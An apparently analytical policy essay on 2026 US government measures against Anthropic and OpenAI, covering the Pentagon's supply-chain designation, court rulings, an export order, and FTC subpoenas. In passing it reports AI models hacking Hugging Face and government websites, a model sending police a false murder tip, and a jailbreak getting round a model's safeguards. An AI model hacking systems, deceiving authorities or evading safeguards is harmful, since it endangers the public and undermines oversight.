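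On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He also raised the possibility of treating the company as essential to national security instead, by using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

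Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that supplies food to army bases from using Claude for payroll.

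Hegseth made the formal determination for the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter on March 4. Many accounts date the designation to February 27, but Trump and Hegseth only posted on social media that day. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered their use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

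### The security case

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that the company had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

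Anthropic refuted the concern about a mid-operation shutdown in court with unrebutted evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. This is harder to rule out, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said it treated Anthropic differently because it didn't trust the company.

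The Pentagon also has an argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will do the job. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

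### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation made under a 2010 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the company didn't meet the definition, that officials had given it no proper chance to respond, and that they had punished it for its speech.

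The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict. On September 25, they upheld the exclusion 2–1.

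The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software company's ability to cut off nonpaying customers might count as a risk.

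Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government's actions harmed the company, but they disagreed about the cause. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and still received its $200 million agreement. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and it acted only when the talks failed.

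Lin saw the events of the same weeks as retaliation. Michael's memo partly blamed the growing risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. Lin thought this made no sense if Michael really believed that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

The email could also mean that officials were using the designation as leverage for better terms. Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Trump banned it across the government or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties. Katsas's court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, so the two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. Their accounts of the government's motives are still hard to reconcile.

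Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

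The financial damage is disputed. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and that more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with it. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

The two sides also kept working together. In April, Anthropic gave several agencies free access to its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. In court, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and a group that included Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, filed another.

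### The export order of June 12

Despite its cooperation over Mythos, Anthropic clashed with the government again on Friday, June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department hasn't published the order, and news reports of it differ. DW, for example, wrote that the White House had ordered Anthropic to suspend the models' use.

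The most direct evidence is Anthropic's June 12 statement, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which said the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By this account, the order didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply without disabling them for everyone. An online service doesn't usually know its customers' citizenship, and checking would have taken time.

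Officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon had apparently reported the jailbreak. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

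Anthropic suspected a "misunderstanding," according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the flaws were minor and that other models had them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law. Because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasons, outsiders can't tell who was right about the jailbreak.

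Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department most likely used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world. If this was the legal basis, it also fits poorly with the reported concern, which was hacking.

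Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions in a letter dated June 30. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. In a notice reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, which fits the official's estimate of a few weeks but is very little time to secure the government's networks. The informal negotiations that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe may have mattered more.

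### The request to OpenAI

By the time Anthropic got its models back, officials had also intervened in OpenAI's plans. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House offices for cyber security and science policy had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at first. Officials were still building a system for testing new models and worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find software flaws.

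OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the day before that agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) reported that officials had chosen the customers and had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. In an announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part, but it didn't say whether officials could remove a partner.

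OpenAI objected to making such arrangements permanent. On July 9, thirteen days after the preview began, it released the model to the public. A White House official denied having given OpenAI any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

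The official cited Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement. But eight days earlier, Lutnick had written that Anthropic's models no longer needed a licence, which means his department had required one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In October, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also asked for marketing material and planned to question the companies' top executives.

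The subpoenas were civil investigative demands, which the agency can use to collect evidence before it accuses anyone of breaking the law. Testimony under such a demand goes to the agency, although CBS News says the agency could make the companies testify before Congress.

The agency had obvious reasons to investigate. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and government websites, and one of Anthropic's had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A developer that had advertised strong safeguards it didn't have might have misled its customers. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on consumer protection grounds the day before.

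FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which makes it harder to separate the agency's inquiry from the administration's wider dealings with these companies. But the FTC sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly planned to contact other companies, so its inquiry looks less like retaliation against Anthropic than the Pentagon's measures do.

### When a request becomes a threat

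American courts have dealt with informal government pressure on private companies, known as jawboning, mainly under the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it found unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what it had done about the listed publications. The Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship.

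In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers and banks to stop doing business with it. The regulator had allegedly offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to go ahead, holding that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but can't use the threat of punishment to suppress its views. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and powers, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

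*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such cases harder to bring. Two states and several social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that particular official requests had caused, or would cause, the removals they complained about. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

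Hegseth's ultimatum had most of the features that mattered in *Vullo*. He set a deadline, said exactly what would happen if Anthropic refused, and had the power to carry out his threat. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute can't involve protected speech. In the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), civil-liberties groups relied on *Bantam Books* to support Anthropic. The Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, a business group that had opposed California's SB 53, also joined the brief.

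The law would give a company in OpenAI's position much less protection. OpenAI called the limited release a response to a request, so it would be hard for the company to argue later that it had no choice. Officials also wanted to limit access to hacking tools rather than silence an opinion, and courts haven't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would have the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* in proving that the government caused the harm, because OpenAI might have chosen a gradual release anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos.

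A company may also give in without anyone threatening it. Suppose it expects a new model to bring in $10 million a day. Agreeing to a 13-day delay costs it $130 million. If it refuses, the government might do nothing or force it to withdraw the model for 18 days. A withdrawal would cost $180 million in sales and, say, another $220 million from customers switching to a competitor. The company does better by agreeing if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above 32.5 percent.

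The government had taken Anthropic's models off the market less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have put the risk that high even if every official it dealt with was polite. A court could consider that background, but only if OpenAI sued and said it had felt forced. OpenAI expected to release the model within weeks, so it had little reason to sue.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

After the June 12 order, Transformer argued that the administration had created the licensing system it claimed to oppose. Transformer considered this the worst kind of licensing because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The request to OpenAI strengthened the argument because this time officials acted before the release.

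But the administration's power in June was closer to a veto it could use when it chose than to true licensing, under which developers need permission to release a model. Nothing in the June events shows that Google or Meta needed such permission. A developer with no reason to expect official interest can release its model without submitting any paperwork.

A veto may be worse than a licence for a developer that attracts the government's attention, because a licensed company knows what evidence it has to submit and when it has permission. Anthropic had already released Fable when the order arrived, and its customers had begun to rely on it. Those customers had no standard they could consult to judge whether another order might follow.

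The evidence for a general licensing system is still limited. Anthropic reportedly refused an informal request and then received a formal order, while OpenAI agreed and received no order. These two cases are consistent with a rule that companies must agree or face sanctions, but they are too few to establish one. Fable was also already on the market, so officials who believed it was dangerous had more reason to act quickly.

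### Would a threshold law have made a difference?

None of the official reasons made public in these four episodes involved training compute. The Pentagon cared about what it could do with Claude, and would have had the same argument over a model trained with 10^24 operations. The Commerce Department and the White House cared about hacking, and the Federal Trade Commission cared about safety incidents and what companies had told their customers. The diffusion rule's unenforced limit of 10^26 operations applied only to sending model weights abroad, whereas the June order also covered foreigners using Anthropic's models online.

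A compute threshold also can't explain why officials restricted these models and not others. xAI, Google and Meta also train very large models, but officials issued no comparable public orders against them. OpenAI struck a new deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

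Supporters of clear rules can still argue that the government would have acted differently under a federal law. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private orders aimed at one company unless the government considers broader safety rules. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, officials worried about a jailbreak could instead have used a known procedure. The Cato Institute's unease about export controls supports the same argument, as does Ramzanali and Lenhart's criticism of regulation by negotiation.

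A statute could also make emergency measures harder to justify in court. Both procurement laws that Hegseth used allow him to exclude a supplier only if "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available. If Congress had created a way to test a model and order changes, a judge could ask why the Pentagon hadn't tried it. This might not help much before a deferential court, since the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a complete break over checking each of the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

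However, a new law doesn't remove an old power unless Congress says so. California's SB 53 was in force throughout 2026 and had no visible effect on these disputes, but a state law couldn't have stopped a federal agency. Executive Order 14409 is a closer comparison because it preserved agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one. A threshold law with a similar clause would leave officials free to do the same.

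A threshold law could also give US officials leverage over developers beyond export controls and procurement rules. Suppose the law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, and one passage of the framework is ambiguous. An official who is angry about a military contract could open an investigation into whether the company had followed that passage. Even if the investigation found no violation, it could occupy the company's lawyers for months and alarm its customers.

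The Pentagon dispute would probably have happened under any of the threshold laws passed or proposed. Those laws cover model safety, not whether a company may refuse particular military uses of its model. Congress could do more by changing the 2018 procurement law to apply only to an adversary, as the older law does. That change would have undermined the D.C. Circuit's main reason for upholding the exclusion.

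In the case of the June order, a new law would be useful mainly for limiting when agencies could use other powers. Congress could let officials suspend a dangerous model for, say, two weeks, with the written reasons and right of appeal that De Mooy proposes. It could then bar them from using export controls to suspend a model, while keeping those controls for ordinary transfers to foreign buyers. Anthropic would have known what it had to answer, and OpenAI would have known how long a refusal could delay it. Both benefits would be the same whether the law applied from 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

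Anthropic's September draft required a court order for any suspension, but the Commerce Department could argue that an order barring only foreigners isn't a suspension. Unless Congress ruled out that reading, the department might still be able to force a model off the market by making it illegal to serve customers whose citizenship the developer doesn't know.
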